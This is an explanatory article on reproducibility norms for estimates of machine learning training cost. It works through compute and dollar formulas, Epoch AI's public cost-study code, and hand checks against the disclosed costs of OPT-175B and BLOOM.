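# Reproducibility norms for estimates of machine learning training cost

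## What a training cost estimate contains and what re-running it requires

The training cost of a machine learning model is what its developer pays for the computing that turns data into a finished model. Developers of the largest models rarely publish that figure, and most developers publish little that others could use to calculate it. According to *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training open models, only 3.4% of models with more than 5,000 downloads come with their training hours, and 7.9% with the number of chips. Outside analysts therefore estimate the cost by collecting what a developer has disclosed, filling the gaps with assumptions and multiplying these inputs to get a dollar figure. Reproducibility norms are the habits and rules about what analysts publish alongside that figure so that someone else can arrive at the same figure and see which parts are measurements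 and which are guesses.

Forecasters are among the main users of training cost estimates. Many plot a measure of AI ability against training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and extend the line. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record behind such forecasts as of 12 August 2026. All 35 open-weight systems in the sample (systems whose trained parameters anyone can download) had a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed systems had none, including every one from 2026. Costa warns against treating these gaps as random, since disclosure depends on the developer and the year.

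Journalists rely on the same small group of analysts. For example, Transformer's article on the size of training runs, *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, draws on a data analyst at Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) describes how policymakers use cost and compute as proxies for a model's capabilities and risks. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), compute thresholds are appealing partly because cost rises with compute, so they mostly spare small firms and academic groups.

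Developers also estimate the cost of each other's models. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui et al., 2026) puts the cost of Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, at more than $1.5 million and compares it with the paper's own model, which cost less than $6,900.

### Two routes to training compute

Analysts count training compute in floating point operations, or FLOP. For a language model they can start from the model itself:

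training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments that make up the training text. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of its database, explains where the 6 comes from. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or 4 more. Generating text requires only the first 2 operations, which is why *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, uses a factor of 2 for running a model and 6 for training it.

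The formula holds for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models are instead mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the analyst has to count only the active ones. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for any one token. Using the total parameter count in the formula would make the estimate about 21 times too high.

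The formula also leaves out attention, the part of the calculation that relates tokens to one another. Attention's share of the total grows with the length of the text the model handles at once. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) gives a full count of 57.9 billion FLOP per token for a model with 8 billion parameters and sequences of 8,192 tokens. Six times the parameter count is 48.2 billion, about 17% less. Reflection AI put the omitted part at about 2% during pretraining (the long first stage of training, on a large body of text) for Beam, whose attention never crosses from one document to the next.

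The other route starts from the hardware:

training compute = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilization

Training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), can be estimated by multiplying chip-hours by 3,600 seconds per hour, peak speed and utilization. Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours each ran. Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for operations per second, and utilization is the share of that speed a training run achieves. Chips fall short of peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI gives 30–50% utilization as typical for large runs. In its worked example, Epoch AI used OpenAI's disclosure that training ImageGPT, a 2020 model, took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. It assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilization, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

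Peak speed is easy to get wrong by a factor of two. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, reaches about 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists it at 1,979 × 10^12 for 8-bit numbers. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* notes that Nvidia's data sheet for its GB200 system gives the speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the numbers. The dense speed, which is the relevant one for ordinary training, is half that.

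When a developer discloses both the operation count and the chip-hours for a training run, an outsider can check one against the other. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian language models, reports 9.06 × 10^21 FLOP and 5,682 H100-hours. Dividing the reported FLOP by the number the chips could have performed in that time at full speed gives a utilization of about 45%, well within Epoch AI's range.

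Beam's pretraining took 21.9 days on 6,144 chips, or 3.2 million chip-hours. Counting from active parameters and tokens gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 13% of the chips' peak over the whole period. Reflection AI's measurements mostly explain why this figure is so low: utilization was 21% in steady running and 18% once slow restarts are included, and only 77% of the elapsed time went into steps that were kept in the final model. Someone who knew only the number of chips and days and assumed 40% utilization would have estimated about 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is three times too high and just over the European threshold.

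Epoch AI prefers to estimate training compute by counting the model's operations when it can, because estimates based on hardware often depend on a guess about utilization. That guess is harder to avoid when estimating cost in dollars, because unless the developer has disclosed its chip-hours, the analyst must assume a utilization rate to convert the FLOP count into chip-hours.

### From compute to dollars

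The conversion takes two lines:

chip-hours = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) use the second line with cloud rental prices. The resulting cloud-price cost is on average about double their amortized cost, which counts the value the hardware loses during training.

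A hypothetical model with 20 billion parameters, trained on 8.3 trillion tokens, would need close to 10^24 FLOP, calculated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If the developer used H100 chips in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization and paid $2 per chip-hour, the run would take about 702,000 chip-hours and cost $1.4 million.

A training cost estimate depends on choices that could reasonably be made differently. Epoch AI usually uses a range of 30–50% for utilization. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

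| Utilization | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.50 | 562,000 | $0.84 million |
| 40% | $2.00 | 702,000 | $1.40 million |
| 30% | $3.00 | 936,000 | $2.81 million |

The cost estimates in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 3.3 for the same model. An analyst who mistakenly used the 8-bit peak speed would get $0.70 million for the middle row.

A reader who sees only "$1.4 million" cannot recover any of this. Published figures have the same problem. *Training Compute Thresholds* puts a run of 10^25 operations at $7 million, while the invented example, scaled up tenfold, gives $14 million. The difference could come from the price of a chip-hour, the utilization, the choice of chip or the costing method, and a reader cannot tell which from the two dollar figures alone.

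The price also changes over time. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, recalculates its H100 rental index every hour, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. In spring 2026, the firm reported a 40% rise in H100 rents in *The Great GPU Shortage*. After that rise, the $1.4 million run would cost about $2 million with the same model and chips.

### Reproducing, replicating and checking against a true cost

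*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report by the US National Academies, distinguishes two terms that many people use interchangeably. Reproducing a result means obtaining it again from the same data, code and methods. Replicating it means asking the same question with newly collected data and getting a consistent answer. For cost estimates, it is useful to count using a new method as replication too, and to add a third test that compares the estimate with what the developer actually paid.

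Reproducing the invented estimate means running the same inputs through the same code and getting $1.4 million. If that fails, the analyst left something out of the published materials or someone made a mistake. If it succeeds, the published materials are complete, but the estimate may still be wrong. The National Academies point out that a second researcher who runs faulty code will repeat the error. For example, anyone who re-ran a script containing the 8-bit peak speed would get $0.70 million. If the code is open, one of those people might read the line and notice the mistake.

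An analyst could replicate the estimate by starting from the number of chips and days instead of parameters and tokens, or by using a different price list. If the two estimates agree, that is stronger evidence than a successful re-run, but only to the extent that their inputs are independent. Two analysts who copy the same wrong parameter count from the same database will agree. A disagreement does not show which analyst is right, but if both have published their inputs, they can usually find which input causes the gap.

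Measuring the error in an estimate requires the true cost, from the developer's invoices or accounts. Such figures are scarce. Cottier and colleagues found only two usable models whose developers had reported both the computing resources and the total cost. Even when an estimate matches the true cost, the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because errors can cancel. For the invented run, combining the wrong peak speed with a price of $4 an hour brings the estimate back to $1.4 million. Developers who disclose their costs are also probably unlike those who do not, and Costa's audit gives some reason to think so. A method that does well on open models may therefore do worse on the closed ones, for which people most want estimates.

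### What an analyst has to publish

The National Academies recommend that computational researchers publish their input data, their methods (ideally in a form a computer can run) and a description of the computing environment. Reproducing a cost estimate requires further information, because many of its inputs are assumptions and "cost" can mean several things.

1. The code, with the versions of the software it depends on. Prose is a poor substitute. Denain and Wu's article gives utilization during reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from trial and error, as 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. A reader with only the article cannot tell which range produced the results. Code without its software versions may not run at all: the National Academies cite an attempt to rebuild the software behind 231 computer-systems studies that succeeded for 108.

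2. A snapshot, meaning a copy of the data fixed at a stated date. If the data come from a database that keeps growing, the same query returns something different next month, and the National Academies conclude that reproduction is then impossible, although replication is not. Price lists behave the same way. In the *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, Sarı calculates each monthly median from whatever offers are listed that month, so the median can shift because a provider has joined or left.

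3. A source for each input. In its estimate of OpenAI's spending in 2024, Epoch AI took the totals from press reports about documents for investors and cautioned that they were not completely reliable. A reader who knows that will treat the result differently from one built on audited accounts. Sources also expose circular reasoning. For some models Epoch AI infers training compute from scores on standard tests, and it advises leaving those entries out of any study of how test scores depend on compute. An analyst who lacks that information would be correlating the scores partly with themselves.

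4. The rule for filling gaps. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported one week of training on one V100 chip but not the number format, which by Epoch AI's reckoning could change the compute by a factor of four. Somebody has to choose. If the rule is missing, a second analyst will choose differently and neither will be able to say why their totals diverge.

5. The scope of the cost. Most estimates cover the final training run, the one that produces the released model, and leave out experiments and failed attempts. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. Scope can even reverse a ranking. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks the whole development of GPT-5 probably used more. Nor is "the final run"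 itself a clear boundary. After pretraining, Beam went through about four weeks of reinforcement learning on some 10,500 chips. If all of them ran throughout, that is about 7 million chip-hours, more than twice the pretraining figure, and a formula that counts only pretraining tokens misses all of it.

6. The currency and its year. A series that mixes dollars of different years blends inflation into the trend in cost. Exchange rates matter for the growing number of Chinese developers. Denain and Wu state that they converted Z.ai's accounts at 7.2 yuan to the dollar, which gives $216 million; at 7.0 the same accounts come to $222 million. The difference is small, but enough to make an exact reproduction fail for no visible reason.

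7. The error range, and what it means. The $0.84–2.81 million in the table pairs every favourable assumption with every other, and every unfavourable one likewise, which is unlikely to happen. Suppose instead that each input has an 80% chance of lying within its range, that the two are independent, and that each follows a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). The 80% range for the cost is then about $1.0–2.4 million. Both ranges are defensible, and a reader who meets either without its definition will misjudge how sure the analyst is. Epoch AI's database uses confidence labels for this purpose, each tied to a stated margin of error. For a total over many models the analyst also has to say whether the errors move together. Denain and Wu draw one utilization and one price in each round of their simulation and apply them to every model. Separate draws for each model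 would let the errors partly cancel, and the total would look more certain than the evidence allows.

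## The public code behind Epoch AI's training cost study

The study by Cottier and colleagues is the fullest published example of this practice. It estimates how fast the cost of training frontier models is rising, and defines these as models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford University posted the paper in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025. They found that the amortized cost of the final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and they put the cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at $40 million. They also published code and data that they say anyone can use to reproduce all of their results.

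### What the repository contains

The code and data are on GitHub in the training-cost-trends repository. It holds snapshots of three tables (AI models, chips and chip prices), a price index file for adjusting for inflation, and dated folders of results. The model table comes from Epoch AI's public database, which listed 796 notable models when Cottier and colleagues drew on it. The live database keeps growing, so an exact re-run depends on the snapshot. In November 2026 the database held over 3,700 models of all kinds, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page.

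Of the 796 models, 276 had a compute estimate and a publication date between October 2015 and the end of 2023. Keeping only those in the top ten at release left 45 in the first version of the paper and 41 in the revision.

The price table is much sparser, with 142 entries for 24 types of chip. Only 90 are rental prices, an average of fewer than four per chip type over more than eight years. Often no entry fits a given model, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing the next best one.

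That rule is in prices.py. The program picks the cloud provider that the developer most likely used, such as Google Cloud for Google's own labs and Microsoft Azure for OpenAI. It then estimates when the developer obtained the chips, by subtracting the training time plus two months from the publication date, and looks for the rental price closest to that date. By default it uses the price for a three-year commitment. If the table has no such price, the program tries other dates or similar chips.

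Cottier and colleagues call the two months an educated guess. They chose three-year prices after asking cloud providers for quotes and learning that customers can negotiate rates well below list prices. The fallbacks take up about 85 lines of code, which the paper summarizes in one sentence. A reader who doubts a fallback can change it in the code and see how much the cost estimates change.

Epoch AI's earlier study, *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), covers 124 systems and also comes with a dataset and a notebook, a document that combines code with its output. It assumes 35% utilization and a two-year working life for all hardware. Training cost grew by a factor of about 3 a year across all systems, but by a factor of only 1.6 a year across the 25 "large-scale" systems. Epoch AI's two studies, both with public code, therefore differ considerably on the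 largest models.

The selection of models probably explains much of the difference. The 2023 study counted a system as large-scale if its compute was well above the trend of its time. When Cottier and colleagues tried selecting models by their distance from the trend, they lost many early models and the cost curve became flatter.

### From the price of a chip to the cost of a run

Cottier and colleagues prefer the amortized method where the data allow it. They begin with what a developer would pay for one chip and its share of the cluster:

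acquisition cost = chip price × server factor × network factor

The server factor accounts for the processors, memory and internal wiring around the chip, and for the server maker's markup. Nvidia sells complete eight-chip servers, so the factor is the price of such a server divided by the price of eight separate chips. It is 1.66 for the A100, Nvidia's main training chip before the H100, and 1.54 and 1.69 for two older chips. For all other hardware, Cottier and colleagues use an average of 1.64.

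The network factor of 1.23 converts the cost of a cluster's servers into the cost of the whole cluster. It is 1 divided by 0.81, because an expert estimated that the equipment connecting the servers makes up 19% of the total cost of an H100 cluster. Another expert estimated 10–20% for A100 clusters.

The hardware loses value as it ages, because newer chips offer more performance per dollar. Cottier and colleagues set the loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. This works out at 28% a year, so a chip loses half its value in a little over two years:

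value at start of training = acquisition cost × 10^(−0.14 × years since the chip became available)

For Nvidia chips, the clock starts 90 days after the chip goes on the market. Where the developer has not disclosed when training began, the study counts back from publication by the training time and another 60 days. The cost of the run is then the value that the hardware loses while it trains the model:

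hardware cost = value at start of training × 0.322 × chip-hours ÷ 8,760

The 0.322 is the loss expressed as a continuous yearly rate (0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10), and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The formula approximates an exponential curve with a straight line. For a year-long run it would give a loss of 32% instead of the exact 28%, but for a run of a month or two the difference is negligible. Cottier and colleagues accept the approximation because they know the total chip-hours more often than they know the number of chips and days separately.

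Electricity comes on top:

energy cost = chip-hours × rated power × average draw × data centre overhead × electricity price

Rated power is the maximum power draw, in kilowatts, of a chip and its share of the server. Average draw is the fraction of that maximum a chip uses in training, which the study sets at 75% for Nvidia chips and 43% for Google's. The overhead, mostly for cooling and power distribution, is a factor of 1.1 for the largest technology companies and 1.25 for everyone else. Energy averages 9% of the total cost of a final training run, so errors in these values have little effect on the total.

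Google's chips, called tensor processing units or TPUs, are harder to price because Google rents them out but does not sell them. For the fourth-generation TPU v4, Cottier and colleagues used an estimated manufacturing cost of about $2,200 as a lower bound and an estimated price of about $12,100 for an Nvidia chip of equal performance as an upper bound. They took the geometric mean, about $5,200, as their price estimate.

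The choice of figure for the chip affects the ranking of the most expensive models. Google's Gemini Ultra comes out at $30 million, below GPT-4, although it used more than twice as much training compute. With the upper figure, it would come out at more than $60 million.

### Why cloud prices give about twice as much

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, twenty times their estimate for the training run. The formulas above account for most of the difference. If the run took three months on A100s and ended in August 2022, the date the study uses, the chips would have been available for about 1.75 years when it started and would have kept 57% of their original value, or $455 million. Over three months they would lose 8% of that, about $37 million, and electricity would add roughly $3 million. OpenAI, or whoever owned the chips, could keep using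 them afterwards.

Cost estimates based on cloud prices are higher because rent has to cover the provider's profit, the building, maintenance and the hours when nobody is renting the chip. The amortized method leaves out the building and the people who run it. It also counts only the hours of training, so if a cluster sits idle for a third of the year, the value it loses in that time does not appear in any model's cost.

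Cottier and colleagues expect public rental prices to overstate the cost for a developer that owns its chips or has a private deal with a cloud company. The cloud-price figure should be closer to what a developer paid if it rented at the going rate. The purchase price is the relevant figure for judging which companies could afford to enter the field.

All of these figures leave out experiments and salaries. Cottier and colleagues added both for four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. To account for experiments, they multiplied the compute of the final run by a factor that most likely lies between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. This raised GPT-4's hardware cost to $90 million. With both additions, staff made up 29–49% of the total.

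The evidence behind the multiplier is patchy. For example, OPT's developers put their total cost at roughly double, but they did so in a footnote to an estimate of carbon emissions.

Later measurements differ. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), in which developers measured their own emissions, reports that development had about half the impact of training, which implies a multiplier of 1.5. The shares that Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax imply multipliers from 4 to 10, but those shares cover all of a company's spending on research computing, not just the work on one model.

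### How firm the growth rate is

Cottier and colleagues estimated the growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of cost against publication date. An error that doubles every cost estimate raises the line without changing its slope. The growth rate can therefore be reliable even when the individual cost estimates are inaccurate, as long as the errors do not change over time. The rate in the revised paper is 2.4 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9.

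They also changed their assumptions one at a time. These are the results in the first version:

| Change to the method | Average change in cost | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware loses 0.10 orders of magnitude a year | −15% | no significant change |
| Hardware loses 0.18 orders of magnitude a year | +10% | no significant change |
| Hardware loses 0.30 orders of magnitude a year | +30% | no significant change |
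| Longer gap between obtaining chips and training | −4% | no change |
| Shorter gap between obtaining chips and training | +10% | no change |
| Cloud prices instead of amortized cost | about double | 2.6× |
| Models trained on Google's chips left out | not applicable | 2.9× |

The depreciation rate has two opposite effects on estimated training cost, which partly offset each other. If hardware loses value faster, it is worth less when training starts, but the run uses up a larger share of what remains.

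Leaving out Google's chips changes the growth rate the most, and the change is statistically significant. It also removes about half the models, leaving 23. The headline growth rate therefore depends partly on the price of about $5,000 that Cottier and colleagues assigned to a chip Google doesn't sell.

Epoch AI has since extended the series to xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which it estimates cost $500 million to train. The growth rate is still 2.4x per year. Most of the models in the longer series were also in the original study, so this is only a partial replication.

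Individual costs are far less certain. The notebook uncertainty.ipynb contains a simulation that draws a value for each input from a range, calculates the cost, and repeats this many times. Some of the ranges are deliberately generous. The server factor, for instance, varies from 1.3 to 2.1, although the three known values all lie between 1.54 and 1.69. The resulting 90% intervals, as multiples of the central estimate, are:

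| Quantity | Nvidia chips | Google chips |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase cost of the hardware | 0.5 to 2 | 0.2 to 4 |
| Amortized hardware and energy | 0.3 to 4 | 0.2 to 5 |

For GPT-4, the interval runs from $12 million to $160 million. Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about the chip price and the chip-hours. The interval has the same relative width for every model trained on Nvidia chips, including those whose developers published the chip-hours, so it is probably too wide for the best-documented models.

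### Re-running OPT-175B by hand

Meta disclosed enough about OPT-175B for a reader to work through the method with a calculator. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that they trained the model on 992 A100 chips. Cottier and colleagues give a training time of 793.5 hours and an A100 price of $15,000. The chip went on sale in May 2020 and Meta published the model on 2 May 2022, so by the study's default rules the hardware was about 1.47 years old when training began.

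| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition cost per chip | $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 | $30,600 |
| Value per chip at start of training | $30,600 × 10^(−0.14 × 1.47) | $19,100 |
| Chip-hours | 992 × 793.5 | 787,000 |
| Hardware cost | $19,100 × 0.322 × 787,000 ÷ 8,760 | $553,000 |
| Energy cost | 787,000 × 0.81 kW × 0.75 × 1.1 × $0.08 | $42,000 |
| Total | | $595,000 |

The energy line assumes 6.5 kilowatts for an eight-chip server and an electricity price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total rounds to $0.6 million, while the paper's figure is $0.7 million. Because the published figure is rounded to one significant digit, the unrounded value could be anywhere from $650,000 to $750,000, and the gap may be as small as 9%.

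Inflation is one likely cause. The paper's formulas do not include it, but Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2024), which republishes the results, gives them in 2023 dollars, adjusted with the US consumer price index. Consumer prices rose by about 18% between 2020, the year of the A100 price, and 2023. Adjusting the hardware cost for that rise brings the total to about $695,000, which matches the paper. But an analyst might equally adjust from 2022, when the model came out. Prices rose only 4% from then to 2023, so the total would be $620,000.

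The table's chip-hours are also slightly low. Meta's figures for the run are 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP in total and 147 × 10^12 FLOP per second for each chip. Dividing the total by the rate gives 812,500 chip-hours, 3% more than in the table. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on a later Meta model, cites the OPT logs for a figure of 34 days on 992 chips, which is 809,000 chip-hours and close to the calculated total.

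The mismatch seems to come from the number of chips. *OPT 175B*, an online page of notes about the model, cites one Meta source for 992 chips and another for 1,024. At 147 × 10^12 FLOP per second each, 1,024 chips would need 793.5 hours to train the model, which is exactly the training time that Cottier and colleagues use. Multiplying that time by 992 chips therefore mixes the two counts.

The start date matters a little more. According to the same notes, training began on 5 November 2021, almost three months before the date the default rule gives. The chips were newer then and worth about 8% more. With the earlier date, the corrected chip-hours and 4% inflation, the total is about $686,000, which also rounds to $0.7 million.

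Two different sets of assumptions therefore lead to the published figure, and readers can't tell from the paper's text which one, if either, Epoch AI used. They could tell from the code, because it has to apply the price index at a specific step and read a specific number of chip-hours from the snapshot.

### What OPT and BLOOM actually cost

Running the code would show how the amortized estimate of $0.7 million was calculated, but not whether it is accurate. To check it, Cottier and colleagues used the logbook that Meta released with the model, in which the team mentions a rate of $2,500 an hour for the cluster, or $1.98 million over 793.5 hours. The amortized estimate is 65% below that figure, and their cloud-price estimate of $1.5 million is 25% below.

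Everyone who runs the code correctly will get the same $0.7 million, but Meta's own rate implies nearly three times as much. A sceptic could take this as proof that reproducibility is irrelevant. The same thing happens in neighbouring fields. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates carbon emissions for many models with a single method. For BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022, its estimate is 220 tonnes, while published figures range from 50 to 80. The difference comes from its assumptions about where the training took place and how the local grid produces electricity.

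Readers can use the published inputs to trace why the OPT estimate missed. Dividing each total by 812,500 chip-hours gives about $0.86 per chip-hour for the amortized method, $1.85 for the cloud-price method and $2.44 for the logbook. The chip-hour counts differ by only a few percent between sources, so the gap in the totals must come mainly from the price per chip-hour.

Rented chips are also a plausible reason for the price gap. The notes on OPT-175B point to terms in Meta's logs that belong to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which suggests that Meta rented the chips. In that case, the amortized figure estimates what the run would have cost an owner, so the method could be unsuitable for this model even if the arithmetic is correct. Cottier and colleagues offer the more general explanation that either the cluster cost more per hour than the number of chips would suggest, or the rate in the log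 was only approximate.

The $1.98 million also seems to be calculated rather than billed, and to assume no interruptions, because 793.5 hours is exactly what the operation count implies for 1,024 chips at full pace. Zhang and colleagues describe at least 35 manual restarts and more than 100 machines taken out of service over two months of the actual run. Training spanned 63 days, which would cost $3.8 million at $2,500 an hour. According to the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, the team had 1,024 chips for three months, which would cost about $5.5 million at the same rate. The true cost of OPT-175B depends on whether downtime and preparation count as part of the training run. Zhang and colleagues released the logbook partly to draw attention to the gap between an estimate that assumes nothing breaks and one that covers the whole of development.

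BLOOM is the other model with enough disclosed data for a check. An international research collaboration trained it on a French public supercomputer, using 1,161,261 A100-hours for the final run. For a March 2022 start, the formulas above give about $790,000 for hardware and $70,000 for energy, for a total of about $0.86 million. Cottier and colleagues' cloud-price estimate is $1.99 million.

BLOOM's developers did not report the cost of the final training run. They had a computing grant of about €3 million. *BLOOM* (2022), their paper on the model, attributes about 37% of the project's emissions to the final run and the rest to smaller models, evaluation and other work. Cottier and colleagues applied that share to the grant and got $1.2 million. The amortized estimate is roughly 30% below this benchmark, and the cloud-price estimate is 66% above it. The benchmark is shaky because it assumes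 that spending was proportional to energy use. BLOOM's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face gives an estimate of $2–5 million in cloud computing for the whole project, and 37% of that is $0.7–1.9 million.

The amortized method underestimated the cost both times, which is consistent with what it leaves out. Cottier and colleagues acknowledge that their absolute figures may be biased and that, if so, billion-dollar training runs could arrive before 2027, the year their trend implies. Both benchmarks fall inside the 90% interval of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, but the interval is so wide that this is weak evidence of accuracy.

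Two models are also a very small sample, and these two are similar. Both have about 175 billion parameters, and both teams used A100s within a year of each other. They can't be used to check the price assigned to Google's chips, or the cost estimate for a closed model such as GPT-4, whose chip-hours are also uncertain.

### Differences between the two versions

The first version of the paper gives a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1 for the growth rate, and the revision gives a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Converting the original interval to the 90% level also gives 2.0 to 2.9, so the revised interval is narrower almost entirely because the level changed, even though four models dropped out of the sample. Stored copies of the web summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), still list the 45 models and the 95% interval, so readers who cite the summary will give different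 numbers from those who cite the revised paper.

The revision also made the main formula clearer. The first version multiplies the hardware's value by a "depreciation factor" and by chip-hours, without stating that 0.14 must be multiplied by the logarithm of 10 or that chip-hours must be converted to years. The revision writes out both steps. The logarithm does appear in a worked example in the first version's appendix, but someone who missed it and put 0.14 straight into both formulas would get $314,000 for OPT's hardware instead of the correct $553,000.

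In three places the revised paper disagrees with itself, and running the code should resolve each of them:

- Growth without Google's chips is 2.9 times a year in one place and 3.0 in another. The first version also gives the rate as 0.47 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of 2.95, so this may be one number rounded in two directions.
- BLOOM's amortized cost is $0.8 million in one sentence and $0.9 million a few lines later. The hand calculation falls between them, at $0.86 million. Rounding could explain the difference, and so could inflation, if one figure is in 2023 dollars and the other is not.
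- The staff share of development cost, leaving out company stock, starts at 21% in the main text and at 19% in the appendix. These shares come from random draws, so a re-run will match exactly only if the script fixes the sequence of random numbers.

Re-running the code would not resolve other uncertainties. The code takes as an input the workload of each contributor to a model, most likely between 5% and 80% of a full-time job for three of the four models. Only the developers know the real figure, and the staff share of the cost depends heavily on this guess.

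## Epoch AI's model database as a shared, changing source

Cottier and colleagues saved a fixed copy of their inputs in a repository, but the database behind those inputs has kept changing. Epoch AI counted 3,545 models in it on 13 June 2026 and 3,731 in late November, an average of just over one new entry a day. The database began as the dataset for a 2022 paper, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, and now includes models from as far back as 1950. The licence lets anyone copy and redistribute the data if they credit Epoch AI.

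### How models and values get into the database

Epoch AI runs a weekly automated search for newly released models through Google's search interface, and staff add others by hand from papers, press releases and news reports. It aims to add major models within two weeks of release, but less prominent ones can take months. Staff also add older models that they had missed.

An entry often starts out incomplete. Epoch AI enters whatever is easy to find when it adds the model and may work out a compute estimate only later, so a blank can mean that nobody has got round to it yet. In late November 2026, the fields that matter most for cost had this coverage:

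| Field | Models with a value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2,377 | 64% |
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Type of chip | 1,199 | 32% |
| Number of chips | 860 | 23% |
| Training time | 558 | 15% |
| Training cost | 225 | 6% |
| Utilization | 63 | 2% |

Each entry has a field for the estimation method and free-text notes for the evidence and the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, from early 2024, told contributors to record where they found each input and to link to a notebook if a calculation had more than about five terms.

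The notes for Llama 2-70B, a 2023 Meta model, calculate training compute in two ways. Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours on A100s, which at 40% utilization gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Multiplying six by 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The results are within 9% of each other, and a reader can quickly check both.

Epoch AI lists the same model's utilization as 0.4191975017. Someone evidently calculated this figure from the compute estimate instead of measuring it, because dividing 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about the midpoint of the two estimates, by what the chips could have done in that time at their peak of 312 × 10^12 FLOP per second gives the same number to all ten digits. Readers therefore can't use the utilization figure as an independent check on the compute estimate.

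### The ImageGPT example

ImageGPT, the model in Epoch AI's worked example of a hardware-based estimate, generates pictures one pixel at a time. The starting point is a sentence in OpenAI's *Image GPT*, the announcement of the model, which puts the training of the version called iGPT-L at roughly 2,500 V100-days. The calculation is:

2,500 chip-days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

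OpenAI supplied only the first number. Epoch AI assumed the 16-bit peak speed because the developer was a major company and the year was 2020. The calculation also assumes that the job ran on V100s and that the 2,500 chip-days cover one training run.

The compute estimate can also be checked against the model's size and training data. *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, by Chen, Radford and colleagues, reports that iGPT-L has 1.362 billion parameters and was trained on a million batches of 128 images. The researchers used two resolutions, and OpenAI did not specify which one the 2,500 V100-days refer to. At 32 × 32 pixels, each image is 1,024 tokens, and multiplying six by parameters by tokens gives 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At 48 × 48 pixels, the same formula gives 2.4 × 10^21. Adding attention with Epoch AI's own formulas raises these to about 1.2 and 3.0 × 10^21.

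The hardware estimate is therefore 2.7 to 7 times the operation count. If the 16-bit assumption is right and the chip-days cover a single run, the real utilization was between 4% and 11%.

The number format may explain the difference. In 32-bit arithmetic a V100 reaches only about 16 × 10^12 FLOP per second, and at 30% utilization that gives 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP, close to the lower count. The counts may also cover different amounts of training, because Chen and colleagues trained each model several times with different learning rates (the size of the adjustment at each step) and then again with extra data. The V100 figure may also have been converted from TPU time, since the paper gives the team's computing resources as 2,048 TPU cores, and OpenAI used the V100 figure to compare iGPT-L with a rival model that needed about 70 V100-days.

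The paper's text mistakenly gives iGPT-L 1.4 million parameters instead of 1.4 billion, so an analyst who copied the figure would get a result a thousand times too low.

The example still illustrates the method. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, and the published details are sufficient to do so here. A reader could find the discrepancy only because the example states each assumption.

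### What the confidence labels mean

Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to nearly every entry. Each label stands for a 90% interval, so the true value should lie outside it about one time in ten.

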